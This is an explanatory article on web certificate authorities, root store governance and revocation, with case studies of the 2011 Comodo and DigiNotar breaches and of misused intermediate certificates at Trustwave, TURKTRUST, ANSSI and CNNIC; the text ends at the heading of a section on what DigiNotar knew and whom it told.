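# Certificate authority failures on the web and how browsers govern trust

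## How website certificates work and who decides which authorities to trust

A website certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named website. Browsers use certificates to tell a real site from an impostor whenever they open a secure ("https") connection. Certificate authorities (CAs), most of them companies and some of them governments, check applicants and sign the certificates. A browser accepts a CA's signature only if it can trace the signature back to a built-in list of trusted CAs, and a few software vendors maintain the main lists.

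The arrangement protects most of what people do online, but it has failed repeatedly. In 2011 an intruder compromised DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and vendors removed it from their lists of trusted CAs. They later withdrew trust from much larger CAs, including Symantec and Entrust.

### One connection, from browser to root

Suppose a customer opens her bank's website. Her browser does not know the bank's public key in advance, and someone who controls the network between them, such as the owner of a café's wireless router, could answer in the bank's place. The bank's server therefore sends a certificate containing its domain name, its public key, start and end dates, and the digital signature of a certificate authority (CA). Only the server should hold the matching private key. Anyone can use the public key to check signatures made with the private key, but not to forge them. During connection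 setup, the server signs fresh data with its private key, which an impostor who has only copied the certificate cannot do.

The browser must also check the CA's signature on the certificate, which requires the CA's public key. That key comes in a second certificate, which the server sends with the first. The second certificate belongs to an intermediate CA, which handles daily signing, and is signed with the key of a root certificate, the CA's top-level certificate. The root certificate is signed with its own key, so its signature cannot establish trust. The browser accepts it because the vendor has placed it in the root store, the built-in list of trusted certificates. *Certificate Root Stores* (Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou, 2022) explains that this chain of certificates may have any length but must end in one that the user's software already holds.

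CAs put an intermediate between the root and the website because a root key is too valuable for everyday use. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and software vendors, sets minimum rules in its *Latest Baseline Requirements*. Under these rules, a root key may sign only when an authorised person gives a direct command. If a thief takes an intermediate's key, the CA can revoke that intermediate and create another. A lost root is far harder to replace because a new one takes two to three years to get into the major root stores, according to Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*.

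A certificate can have more than one chain to a trusted root. A CA that is not yet in the root stores can ask an established CA for a cross-signature, a second certificate for the same key that chains to the established CA's root. Let's Encrypt started with a cross-signature from the CA IdenTrust. Hiller, Amann and Hohlfeld (2020), in *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing*, examined 225 million certificates and found one intermediate that browsers could trace to a trusted root by more than 45 million paths. When a vendor wants to stop trusting a CA, blocking one path may therefore leave another open.

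### What the CA vouches for

The CA's signature guarantees less than most users probably assume. Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, a CA that issues a certificate warrants that it had a procedure for verifying that the applicant controlled the domain or had the right to use it, that it followed the procedure, and that it described the procedure accurately in its published practice statement. In this procedure, called domain validation, the CA typically gives the applicant a random value, too long to guess, and looks for it on the website or in the domain's entry in the Domain Name System, the internet's public directory of names.

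So the CA warrants that it followed an approved method at a particular time. If it followed the method correctly but an impostor deceived it into issuing a certificate, it has arguably kept its promise. Since March 2026, a CA may reuse a domain check for up to 200 days and issue a certificate valid for up to 200 days, so on its last day a certificate can depend on a check about 400 days old.

The CA does not vouch for the site's honesty. A fraudster who registers a name that resembles the bank's can pass domain validation for that name because he controls it. A basic, domain-validated certificate also does not identify the person or company behind the site. CAs make further checks only for certificates that name an organisation or an individual.

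Relying parties, the people who accept a certificate and bear the harm if it is false, also have little recourse when a CA breaks its warranty. The warranty covers them, but the same rules let a compliant CA disclaim liability for their losses and let a non-compliant one try to limit it. Software vendors are better protected, because any CA that is not a government must indemnify them against claims over its certificates, unless the vendor's own software caused the loss by mishandling a certificate.

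### Why the weakest authority sets the level of security

The chain check does not tie a domain to a particular CA. However carefully the bank chooses its CA, the customer's browser would normally accept a certificate for the bank's name from any other CA in the root store. Purushothaman and colleagues note that a malicious CA could in theory impersonate any website, not only those of its customers. A domain owner can publish a record of the CAs it permits, but the CAs themselves check that record, so it does not stop a CA that is dishonest or controlled by an intruder.

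An attacker with a false certificate also needs some control over the victim's network connection, according to Mozilla's *CA/Maintenance and Enforcement*, a guide to how the maker of the Firefox browser handles CA problems. The most likely attacks are therefore either very local, such as through a rogue wireless hotspot, or very broad, which in practice means attacks by governments.

A small calculation shows how the risk adds up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a root store holds 100 authorities, that each has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in any year, and that the failures are independent. Each CA taken alone looks excellent, with one failure expected in a thousand years. The chance that all 100 get through a given year is 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times:

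1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 1 − 0.905 = 0.095

That is a 9.5% chance of at least one serious failure a year, and about 63% over ten years. Real stores are roughly this size. In 2022 Purushothaman and colleagues counted 55 organisations behind Mozilla's root certificates, 59 behind Apple's and 133 behind Microsoft's, though not all of those certificates were valid for websites. At the same assumed rate, the yearly chance would be 5.4% with 55 organisations and 12.5% with 133.

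The assumption that CAs fail independently is doubtful because they rely on the same approved validation methods and often on similar software, so one flaw can affect several of them. This does not make 9.5% an underestimate of the chance that at least one fails. That chance cannot exceed 10%, the sum of the separate chances, however the failures are related, and it would be only 0.1% if all 100 CAs always failed together. Shared flaws do raise the chance of many failures at once, which would be harder to handle because vendors could not remove dozens of CAs in a week without breaking a large part of the web.

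The assumption of equal risk is no more realistic. If one careless CA has a 5% chance of failure and the other 99 have a 0.05% chance each, the chance that at least one fails is 9.6%, almost the same as before, but more than half of that risk comes from a single organisation. A vendor could reduce the figure to 4.8% by removing that CA, but identifying it is difficult.

### The root programs and their rules

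Root programs are the teams and policies that determine which authorities enter, stay in or leave a root store. The four main programs belong to Mozilla, Apple, Microsoft and Google's Chrome browser, and they work quite differently.

Mozilla changes its policy only after public consultation, and a CA that objects to a decision can appeal to a committee of Firefox's technical leaders. Mozilla's list of trusted CAs has influence beyond Firefox, as Ubuntu and Android had based theirs largely on it when Purushothaman and colleagues compared the lists. Microsoft makes its own decisions, and its *Program Requirements* let it demand that a CA revoke a certificate or apply for an exception within 24 hours. They also allow government CAs to certify websites only under their own government's domains. Apple published the least about its criteria in 2022, but it now keeps its policy on GitHub, a public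 site for sharing code and documents.

Chrome used to rely on the operating system's root store. Google began giving Chrome its own in 2022, and according to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), Chrome now uses it everywhere except on iPhones and iPads, where Apple's policies prevent it. Google adds and removes roots at its "sole discretion", and a change usually reaches users within 24 hours of its release. Apple moves more slowly. In slides for a Forum meeting, Apple (2026) described finalizing its autumn changes by the end of June, for systems that receive them around September.

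Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) states the test for staying in a root store most plainly, requiring that a root's value to Chrome's users exceed the risk of keeping it. Because the system is only as secure as its weakest CA, one that hardly any website uses adds about as much risk as a popular one, but almost no benefit. The stores' contents suggest that there is room to cut. Purushothaman and colleagues examined about 585,000 trusted certificates in use and found only 27 that just one of Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla accepted, even though Microsoft's store included 69 organisations that appeared in neither of the others. Website owners therefore lose little from such differences, but a longer list exposes its users to more risk.

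All four programs rely on the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and vendors vote, for detailed rules. The Forum adopted the first Baseline Requirements in November 2011, and they took effect in July 2012. The Forum states that these rules bind CAs only once software suppliers adopt and enforce them. Root programs can also set stricter rules than the Forum's, and Mozilla gives its own policy precedence wherever the two conflict.

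Vendors cannot inspect every CA themselves, so they require outside audits at least once a year, with no gaps between the periods covered. The two main schemes are WebTrust, which comes from the North American accounting profession, and a set of standards from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The auditor must be independent of the CA and gives an opinion on whether the CA's processes and controls meet the scheme's criteria. Each quarter between audits, the CA itself checks a random sample of at least 3% of the certificates it has issued.

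Even the vendors doubt how much an audit proves. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) says that traditional audit reports give "only limited visibility" into the controls and tests behind the auditor's conclusion. For audit periods that start in July 2027 or later, Mozilla will require a second, more detailed report on what the auditor tested, how, and which controls fell short. CAs must give Mozilla this report within 30 days if asked, but they need not publish it, so outsiders will still see only the summary opinion.

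The root programs pool their records in the Common CA Database (CCADB). Under the CCADB (2026) policy, a CA must disclose every intermediate within seven days of creating it and before it starts issuing trusted certificates. The CA must also file its practice statements and audit reports there. The database shows vendors who can sign certificates, which they could not learn from chain checks alone because a browser sees an intermediate only when a server sends it. The policy treats adverse audit findings as evidence that audits work, not as automatic grounds for removing a CA. This is sensible if the alternative is that CAs shop for lenient auditors.

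### Revocation, blocklists and public logs

When a certificate turns out to be false or unsafe, the CA is supposed to revoke it, which means declaring it invalid before it expires. The CA/Browser Forum allows 24 hours once the CA has evidence that a site's private key has leaked or that a domain check was unreliable. The limit is five days for most other faults, including mere rule violations, and seven days for intermediate certificates.

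A revocation helps only if it reaches the browser. CAs have traditionally published revocations in downloadable lists (certificate revocation lists, or CRLs) and through servers that answer queries about single certificates (the Online Certificate Status Protocol, or OCSP). Neither method works well at the scale of the web. Google has reported CRLs of nearly 100 megabytes. An OCSP query reveals to a third party which site the user is visiting, and the answer may not come in time.

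Browser makers then had to decide what to do when a check could not be completed. If browsers refused to connect, a breakdown at one CA could make every site it had certified unreachable, so browsers often ignored the failure and connected anyway. But an attacker who can use a false certificate already controls part of the victim's network, and can therefore block the check. In 2020 Hiller and colleagues described both methods as mostly unused.

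Vendors responded by sending out blocklists with the browser or its updates. Mozilla's is OneCRL, Google's are CRLSets, and Microsoft keeps a "Disallowed" list for Windows. The browser can check these lists without sending a query when it connects, so an attacker on the network has no query to block. According to Google, a CRLSet by default covers all revoked CA certificates, but it covers revoked website certificates only if the CA recorded the reason as a compromised key or a withdrawn privilege. Under the Forum's rules, a CA that revokes a certificate because of an unreliable domain check is to record a different reason, "superseded". Chrome's automatic block can therefore miss a certificate that an impostor got by deceiving the check, at least under the defaults Google described in November 2025.

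Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that helps people notice false certificates, which browsers cannot blocklist until someone finds them. Major browsers require certificates to appear in these logs. Before issuing a certificate, the certificate authority (CA) submits a near-final version to a log. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is in effect its operator's promise to publish the entry within a set period, usually a day. The browser looks for such timestamps when it checks the certificate. A bank can then watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never ordered. Logging does not prevent false certificates, so an attacker may still be able to use one for hours or days before it is detected. Because the timestamp comes from the log and not from the CA, a browser vendor can also refuse everything a CA issues after a chosen day without worrying that the CA will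 backdate its certificates. Google phases out roots in this way, letting older certificates run until they expire.

### Four kinds of failure

It is useful to separate certificate authority failures into four kinds, because they call for different remedies. Vendors group very different events under one term. Microsoft's *Security Incident Response Requirements*, for example, counts both a stolen private key and a single mis-issued certificate as a "security incident".

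An attacker can sign certificates as a CA by copying its private key, taking over the machine that uses the key, or working out a key that the CA generated too predictably. The attacker bypasses the CA's checks on applicants, and the CA may not know what the attacker has signed.

When validation fails, the CA's key is still safe, but the CA has certified the wrong party because someone deceived the domain check or because the CA, or a partner acting for it, skipped the check. The CA usually has a record of what it issued, which greatly affects the response. Mozilla's minimum response is to ask for an incident report if the CA can list a small number of mis-issued website certificates, and to distrust the intermediate and the root at once if the number is unknown.

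A CA can break the rules without making a false statement, for example by formatting a field wrongly, missing a revocation deadline or failing to produce its audit. The term mis-issuance covers harmless format errors as well as certificates for sites the holder does not control, so a count of mis-issued certificates is a poor measure of danger. Repeated breaches are still evidence of how well the CA runs the parts of its business that outsiders cannot see.

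A browser vendor can also lose confidence in the people who run a CA. Mozilla treats deliberate violation, deception and concealment as warning signs in themselves, and a pattern of neglect can also lead to distrust. A change of owner can put trust in doubt too, since Google warns CAs not to assume that trust passes to a buyer. A vendor may act on such grounds without evidence of a false certificate, which makes these decisions the hardest to justify to the CA. Many cases start as another kind of failure and end in a loss of confidence, typically when a CA hides a theft or plays down a breach. For any kind of failure, Mozilla also considers whether its response would hurt users more than the original problem, since every site that depends on a distrusted CA needs a new certificate.

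Proof-checking hardware for AI would raise the same question of who may sign. This proposed chip would let an AI system run or act only after verifying a mathematical proof that a safety specification is met. Someone would have to vouch that each chip is genuine and that the specification is the approved one. If any one of several bodies could do so for any chip, safety would be limited by the least careful of them.

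## Comodo in 2011 and the risks of letting others issue on an authority's behalf

Many organisations that appear in no root store can still get trusted certificates issued, because CAs delegate work to them. In March 2011 an attacker broke into an Italian business partner of Comodo, then one of the largest CAs. He used the partner's account, without access to Comodo's keys, to order nine certificates for sites that included Google, Yahoo and Skype.

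### Three ways to delegate

The simplest kind of partner is a reseller, which sells certificates and forwards the orders to the CA. The CA still checks that the applicant controls the domain, and still signs the certificate. A dishonest reseller can submit a false order, but it should fail the CA's check.

A registration authority (RA) checks certificate requests, and the CA signs those the RA approves. An RA, or a thief with its password, can therefore get a certificate for any name that the CA's systems do not block. But because the RA holds no signing key, every certificate passes through the CA's machines, so the CA can see and revoke it.

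Delegation goes furthest when an outside organisation holds the key of an intermediate CA. The organisation can then sign a certificate for any website without asking the CA that delegated to it, which may never see the certificate. Browsers accept these certificates although no browser vendor has vetted the organisation. Princeton CITP's *Turktrust Certificate Authority Errors Demonstrate The Risk of "Subordinate" Certificates* equates leaking one such intermediate with leaking the authority of all CAs combined, since intermediate certificates usually carry no limit on names. A cross-signature can give another CA's key similar power, as when Sectigo, formerly Comodo's certificate business, cross-signed for eMudhra.

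These labels are used loosely. For example, Comodo called its Italian partner a registration authority in one statement and a reseller in another. The label mattered less than the fact that the partner's account could approve its own orders.

### The attack of 15 March 2011

Netcraft's *Two further Comodo RA accounts compromised* identifies the partner as GlobalTrust. Comodo (2006) had announced an alliance with GlobalTrust more than four years earlier. According to eWeek's *Comodo Hacker Exploited Insecure Passwords to Generate SSL Certs*, the man who later claimed responsibility for the attack wrote that he had found weaknesses in two Italian sites, GlobalTrust.it and InstantSSL.it. On the server he found TrustDLL.dll, a program file that InstantSSL.it used to send certificate requests to Comodo. In a reply that Markham (2011) posted as *Responses from Comodo*, Comodo told Mozilla that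 his account was broadly accurate. It added that the reseller had written the file and that Comodo had not known it existed.

Once inside the partner's account, the attacker created a new user name and submitted orders from a list he had evidently prepared, according to Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011). Between 6 and 8 pm, Comodo's system issued nine certificates. Three were for login.yahoo.com, and there was one each for mail.google.com, www.google.com, login.live.com, login.skype.com and addons.mozilla.org, where Firefox users download extensions. The ninth was for "global trustee", which is not a web address.

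Two safeguards should have stopped him. For most orders, Comodo emailed an address connected with the domain and waited for confirmation, but just under 9% of its RAs, including this one, could order certificates without that step. Comodo also flagged orders for famous names, but had switched this check off for a small number of RA accounts. Robin Alden of Comodo disclosed both facts two weeks after the attack in a thread on Mozilla's public policy list, Schultze's *Web Browsers and Comodo Announce A Successful Certificate Authority Attack* (2011). Alden explained that Comodo had worried about partners who might skimp on their checks and had not adequately considered that someone might take over a diligent one.

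An internal check at Comodo caught the orders almost immediately, according to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), and Comodo revoked all nine certificates and suspended the account. Comodo told Mozilla at 9:47 pm GMT the next day. Because the attacker might block revocation queries, browser makers also wrote the nine serial numbers into their browsers. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, made that change about three hours after Comodo's message to Mozilla. Mozilla released its update on 22 March.

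The public heard nothing until then, but security researcher Jacob Appelbaum had noticed the new list of serial numbers in Chromium's public code on the evening of 16 March and worked out that a CA had probably failed. He described this in the Tor Project's *Detecting Certificate Authority compromises and web browser collusion* (2011). Mozilla had kept quiet because it feared that the attacker would block its security updates. It soon called its silence "the wrong decision", because users could have protected themselves earlier.

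Comodo's system had also signed the nine certificates directly with a root key. If each registration authority had had its own intermediate, a browser maker could have blocked everything from GlobalTrust by blocking a single intermediate. Mozilla therefore asked Comodo to set up a separate intermediate for each registration authority while keeping all the keys itself.

### What is known of the attacker

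Comodo concluded that this was "likely to be a state-driven attack" because the main internet address was in Tehran, the targets were communication services and not banks, and, in its view, only someone who controlled the Domain Name System could use the certificates. The last reason was wrong. Stephen Schultze pointed out in Markham's thread that anyone able to intercept traffic along its route could have used them. Comodo's chief executive told eWeek that state involvement was his opinion and added, "I don't have proof."

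Within days, a self-described lone Iranian hacker claimed the attack. He later gave the journalist Cyrus Farivar an interview, published as *Comodohacker speaks* (2011). He also posted code recovered from TrustDLL.dll, which is good evidence that he had broken into the partner's server, though not that he worked alone. The computer scientist Peter Gutmann thought the attacker had behaved like an amateur by taking a few certificates for famous sites, trying one on a server and doing nothing more with it.

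The harm was probably small. The only certificate Comodo knew the attacker had received was one of those for login.yahoo.com, and when he tested it, Comodo's server reported that it had been revoked. Mozilla cautioned that an interceptor could have blocked such revocation checks, so their absence did not prove that nobody had used the certificates. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the incident came close to an internet-wide "security meltdown" (EFF). That seems a fair description of what could have happened if someone who controlled a country's network had used the certificates.

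The attacker tried again on 26 March through another partner's account, but Comodo's new controls stopped him. Alden at first reported two more break-ins, but Comodo later attributed one of them to a partner's login error. The hacker claimed to have compromised three partners in all.

### Why Comodo kept its place in the root stores

Kathleen Wilson, who handled CA matters for Mozilla, wrote in Schultze's thread that she was "extremely concerned" about Comodo's history and that Mozilla could withdraw trust from its roots. She argued against doing so because Comodo had found the problem itself, revoked the certificates, and then told the browser makers. It could easily have said nothing, and it knew that its earlier incidents might count against it. In April she confirmed that Mozilla would leave the roots in place and would require an audit of each RA before Comodo could use it again. By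 then Comodo had stopped letting any of its partners approve certificates.

The other reason was Comodo's size. Mozilla had hesitated even to advise users to stop trusting Comodo, because this would have broken a significant part of the legitimate web. *New Directions for Trust in the Certificate Authority Ecosystem* (2018) cites a 2013 measurement in which Comodo accounted for 11.8% of certificates.

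Critics on the list also had a strong case. Comodo had a similar failure in 2008 with a partner called CertStar, and afterwards told Mozilla that it had added its own domain check "in the vast majority of cases". Mozilla never confirmed that Comodo had added the check in the remaining cases. Schultze argued that leniency encouraged CAs to confess failures instead of taking care to prevent them, and Gutmann asked how anyone could know that Comodo had caught every earlier break-in. Erwann Abalea said that a CA needs the browser to get into its store, but that the dependence reverses once it is in, because users would blame the browser for broken sites.

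Wilson's argument seems right, since a CA that expects to be removed for admitting any failure will stop admitting them, but it does not explain why Mozilla had left a known gap unchecked for more than two years. Comodo was both candid and large, so its case cannot show how much each factor mattered. *New Directions* found that none of the CAs Mozilla had delisted or distrusted after an incident up to mid-2017 was among the ten largest.

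### Four intermediates that signed for other people's sites

Comodo could at least see what its partner had ordered. Andy Steingruebl of PayPal pointed out in the same thread that Comodo could not have seen what a partner with its own signing key issued. Four cases over the next four years supported his point. In each, an intermediate certificate ended up in a device that intercepts encrypted traffic. When an employee opens a secure site, such a device connects to the real site in the employee's place, makes a false certificate for it on the spot, and reads everything that passes. The browser shows no warning if the device's signing certificate chains to a trusted root.

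Trustwave, an American security company and CA, sold an intermediate for this purpose. In a notice of 26 January 2012, preserved by Appelbaum (2012) in *the CA sub-CA smoking gun*, Trustwave called such sales "common practice" among CAs and announced that it would revoke "all subordinate roots" of this type. In a later statement, now published under the name of the security company LevelBlue, it said there was only one. The customer was a company that wanted to stop data leaking from its internal network. It had the device on its premises, but the key was stored in a hardware security module, which is designed so that keys cannot leave it. Trustwave had also audited the site.

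In *Remove Trustwave Certificate(s) from trusted root certificates*, an entry in Mozilla's public bug tracker, a user asked Mozilla to remove Trustwave's roots. He objected that locking up the key did not stop the customer from routing other people's traffic through the device. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, stressed that Trustwave had known its customer would sign certificates for websites the customer did not own. He contrasted this with the usual reason for issuing such intermediates, which is that a company wants to make many certificates for its own internal servers. But the developer Kai Engert argued that Trustwave was surely not alone, and that Mozilla should first announce the penalty and give every CA a month to disclose similar conduct. Mozilla closed the request without removing the roots, and its next step was close to Engert's proposal.

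In a letter of 17 February 2012, Mozilla told all CAs that intermediate certificates used to intercept traffic were unacceptable, even on a closed network (summarised in Nightingale, 2012, *Message to Certificate Authorities about Subordinate CAs*). CAs had until 27 April to revoke any such certificates and destroy the hardware holding the keys. SecurityWeek reported that after that date Mozilla might remove the roots of a CA that had not complied, along with those of any other CA that had cross-signed them.

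TURKTRUST, a Turkish CA, unknowingly gave two customers the power to sign certificates. An intermediate's certificate differs from a website's mainly in a few fields that permit its holder to sign others, and CA software fills these in from templates. In mid-2011 TURKTRUST's staff copied a set of templates from a test system to the live one. Two were test templates for intermediates, and on 8 August the live system used them for two customers who had ordered ordinary website certificates. Two days later another order failed because a template was missing, so the staff replaced the whole set. This fixed the fault but hid the earlier mistake, as Mert Özarar of TURKTRUST explained in Schultze's thread *Turktrust SubCA abuse and MITM'ing* (2013). An outside audit that November did not find the two certificates.

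One customer's certificate was soon revoked. The other customer, Ankara's transport operator EGO, used its certificate on a webmail server for more than a year, then moved it to a firewall on 6 December 2012. The firewall appears to have begun issuing false certificates automatically, including one for Google's domains. Chrome detected the false Google certificate on 24 December, and Google blocked the intermediate certificate a day later, according to Google's *Enhancing digital certificate security* (2013).

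TURKTRUST said it found nothing unusual in its logs of revocation queries. This was weak evidence, because the false Google certificate contained no address for such queries. William Madell showed this by posting the certificate's contents in the thread. Still, probably nobody at EGO set out to deceive outsiders. The sanctions were mild. Google stopped showing the Extended Validation mark for TURKTRUST's certificates, and Mozilla suspended the addition of a new TURKTRUST root (Coates, 2013, *Revoking Trust in Two TurkTrust Certificates*). Wilson also requested an extra audit of how TURKTRUST managed changes to its systems.

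France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, ran a CA for the government. In December 2013 Google found false certificates for several Google domains, all chaining to an ANSSI root. The French Treasury held the intermediate certificate that signed them and had used it in a device that inspected its staff's traffic on a private network. Google blocked the intermediate and then restricted ANSSI's root to French domain endings, an early use of the name constraints that vendors later placed on other government CAs.

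The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs China's national domain, issued an intermediate certificate to MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company. MCS had agreed to sign certificates only for domains it had registered. But it put the private key in an interception device instead of a secure module, and in March 2015 Google again found false certificates for its own sites. Google removed CNNIC's roots from its products, with a temporary exception for existing certificates, and Mozilla rejected any certificate CNNIC issued from April 2015 on.

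The difference in punishment fits the timing and each CA's conduct better than it fits the harm, since no case produced proof of an attack on the general public. Trustwave disclosed its sale before Mozilla had spelled out the ban, and TURKTRUST had made a clerical mistake. CNNIC had deliberately given an outsider an unlimited key three years after Mozilla's warning, with only a contract to restrict how the outsider used it.

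Luck also played a part in finding these intermediates. In three of the four cases the evidence was a false certificate for a Google site, and Google makes a browser and monitors certificates for its own domains. A device that intercepted only connections to a regional bank might have run undetected for years.

### How many keys could sign for any site

In a 2013 study, Durumeric and colleagues found more than 1,800 CA certificates that could sign for any website, a figure that O'Neill, Heidbrink and colleagues (2016) cite in *TrustBase*. One organisation can hold many such certificates, so there were fewer independent points of failure than that, but the certificates still far outnumbered the names listed in a root store.

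That figure is now out of date. CAs have since had to disclose their intermediates in the vendors' shared database, so anyone can count the certificates, but it is harder to tell who controls them. The database has a field for each intermediate's owner, but as of the discussion in *Reliability of "Subordinate CA Owner" Field*, no automated check confirmed that CAs had filled it in correctly. A CA also cannot disclose intermediates it does not know about, such as the two that TURKTRUST unknowingly issued in 2011. Public certificate logs help here because someone other than the CA can spot the entry.

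### The rules that followed, and what delegation is good for

Mozilla began to revise its policy on RAs and intermediates within weeks of the Comodo attack. From 2013 it required every intermediate to be either technically limited to particular names or publicly disclosed and audited like the CA itself. In 2022 it consulted CAs about public review of intermediates run by outsiders without such limits. Such arrangements are still legitimate, and DigiCert, a large American CA, has a separate policy for third parties that issue website certificates under its roots.

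The remedy for RAs was simpler. In the 2011 thread, Ben Bucksch argued that any company able to approve certificates was in effect a CA, and that Mozilla should ban CAs from delegating that power. The Baseline Requirements eventually imposed a partial ban. A CA may still let an outside party verify, for instance, that a company exists, but it must perform domain validation itself. The change came too late to prevent a similar failure at Symantec, whose Korean partner CrossCert issued certificates without proper checks.

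CAs had real reasons to delegate. Alden defended the Italian partner by saying that it spoke its customers' language and knew them well, which does help in judging whether a business registration is authentic. Partners also bring in customers whom a distant CA would not reach. One reader of Google's post on TURKTRUST warned that few CAs accepted customers from Iran and Syria, and that removing TURKTRUST would push sites there towards a national CA that he considered compromised. Mozilla took the region's needs seriously enough to list a TURKTRUST root limited to Turkish and Iranian domains among its options. A large company may want its own intermediate because it needs thousands of certificates for its servers and does not want to order them one at a time.

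Price competition also encourages CAs to delegate, but it is a weaker justification for doing so. Eddy Nigg, who ran the competing CA StartCom, pointed out that CAs that refused to use RAs gave up revenue and paid more for their controls. A careless CA could therefore undercut a careful one, while everybody's users bore the risk. Paul van Brouwershaven, whose company sold certificates, quoted Comodo's instructions to web hosts, which let a host rely on its existing relationship with a customer and confirm the check by ticking a box.

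Delegating to partners keeps most of its benefit even if they don't decide who controls a domain. Domain control can be tested automatically from anywhere, in any language, at almost no cost. Local knowledge matters when verifying the identity of a company or person, and CAs may still delegate that check. An organisation that needs many certificates can have an intermediate certificate restricted to its own domain names.

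## The compromise and removal of DigiNotar in 2011

In July 2011, an intruder made false certificates on the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA much smaller than Comodo. Comodo could list its nine false certificates within hours, but DigiNotar never found out how many the intruder had made. It kept the break-in secret for about six weeks, while someone used one of the certificates to intercept Google traffic across Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of learning this, and three weeks later it was bankrupt. The Dutch state, which relied on DigiNotar for some of its own certificates, had to replace them in a hurry.

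A group of notaries founded DigiNotar in 1998, and by 2011 the security company VASCO owned it. Besides ordinary website certificates, DigiNotar sold "qualified" certificates, which people used to make electronic signatures as binding as handwritten ones. It also issued certificates under PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's own certificate system. The best evidence on the break-in comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar hired on 30 August. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, by Fox-IT's chief executive (Prins, 2011), gave first findings within a week, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gave the full account a year later.

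### From a web server to the signing keys

DigiNotar protected its CA servers well against physical intrusion. The servers were in a room behind interlocking doors, a hand scanner and a PIN pad, and the private keys were in a hardware security module. A firewall divided the network into 24 segments, but its rules contained many exceptions.

On 17 June the intruder broke into two public web servers through known flaws in outdated website software. One server held a file with the password to a database in the office network, and the firewall let the server connect to that database. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that by 29 June he was running remote desktop sessions through tunnels disguised as secure web traffic, and that on 1 July he reached the network segment that held the CA servers. These servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so one administrator's password gave access to all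 of them. According to Prins, the password was weak enough to crack by trying combinations. The intruder gained control of all eight CA servers.

The intruder could issue certificates without copying the private keys, because the hardware security module signed whatever a CA server sent it, as long as an employee had activated the key with a smartcard. Some keys were always active because the servers used them to sign revocation lists automatically. The intruder's first attempts, on 2 July, failed. On 10 July at 13:05 he succeeded with a certificate for google.com and all its subdomains, and by midnight he had made 283 certificates. He added 124 on 18 July and another 124 on 20 July, bringing the known total to 531.

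The names on the fraudulent certificates included Skype, Facebook, the Tor Project, the CIA and Mossad. Another 187 had names such as "VeriSign Root CA", but none of the certificates that Fox-IT recovered could sign others. The intruder left a message containing a Persian phrase that had appeared after the Comodo attack. He normally connected through other people's machines, but once connected directly for a few seconds, apparently by mistake, from a subscriber's line in Iran.

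### Why DigiNotar could not revoke only the false certificates

A CA revokes a certificate by its serial number, but DigiNotar's logs recorded the name on each new certificate and not its serial number. Of the 531 false certificates in the logs, Hoogstraaten and colleagues could find only 333, including one that a user in Iran had posted online. For the other 198, they had a log entry but no serial number to revoke. They also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Some of these probably belonged to the missing 198, while others may have come from software errors or unfinished orders.

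The count of 531 false certificates was a minimum, because the CA servers kept their own logs and the intruder therefore controlled the record of what he had done. He had also deleted entries from the databases. On the server that issued government certificates, logging stopped for eight hours on the night he arrived. The main public server's log had a gap of six and a half hours after the first large batch. He could also have copied a database, issued certificates and then restored the copy, which would have removed every trace. Fox-IT recognised the false certificates by their conspicuous names and might have missed one for an ordinary Dutch company.

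DigiNotar could not safely keep even the certificates it knew it had issued, because its software may have been able to produce a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, differing only in the public key. Certificates dated before the break-in were therefore doubtful too. Revoking the shared serial number would disable both certificates, so DigiNotar could not revoke the false one alone. Fox-IT concluded that DigiNotar had to revoke all certificates from the affected CAs and that software makers had to remove those CAs. The only exception was a CA for shop payments, whose smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout.

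DigiNotar's revocation server, like others at the time, returned "good" for any serial number that DigiNotar had not revoked, even one it had no record of issuing. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to return "revoked" for every number missing from the company's records. This was only a partial remedy, because an attacker could still block the query or duplicate a genuine number. The lasting remedy was to keep a record of issued certificates outside the CA's control, as Certificate Transparency later did.

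### The warning in Iran

On 28 August a user in Iran wrote on a Google help forum that Chrome had blocked Gmail with a certificate warning. Other browsers would have accepted the certificate, but Chrome checked it against a list of the keys expected for Google's sites. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, GOVCERT.NL, which contacted DigiNotar the next day. DigiNotar's staff could not find the certificate in their system. To revoke it, they had to make a second certificate with the same serial number and revoke that one.

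DigiNotar's revocation server logged browsers' queries, creating a record of the attack that no one noticed at the time. Between 30 July and 29 August, it returned the status "good" 654,313 times for the false Google certificate, to 298,140 different internet addresses. The first three queries came from an address the intruder had also used to reach DigiNotar's network. Large numbers of queries began arriving on 4 August. Hoogstraaten and colleagues placed 95% of the addresses in Iran. A sample of the rest consisted mainly of proxies and similar relays, which people in Iran could have been using.

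The figure of roughly 300,000 counts IP addresses, though it is often read as a count of victims. A family or an office may share one address, and one person may use several. The figure also omits users of Internet Explorer 6, which was still in use at the time but did not send the certificate-status queries on which the count was based. A query is good evidence that a browser received the false certificate, but not that anybody read the user's mail. The attacker could have done so, and Prins warned that a stolen login cookie would have given access to the whole mailbox. He advised everyone in Iran to log out and preferably to change their passwords.

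The records do not identify the attacker either. The queries rose in peaks and then suddenly dropped, and the attack also affected people using foreign relays. Fox-IT thought forged Domain Name System answers explained this better than interception equipment at Iranian internet providers. An attacker can forge such answers without the providers' help, but the choice of targets still makes a state operation plausible.

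The attack was also shorter than some accounts suggest. The intruder made his first certificate on 10 July, and the queries for the Google certificate cover a single month. *Analysis of 'Operation Black Tulip'*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, cites reports of two months of eavesdropping.

### What DigiNotar knew and whom it told

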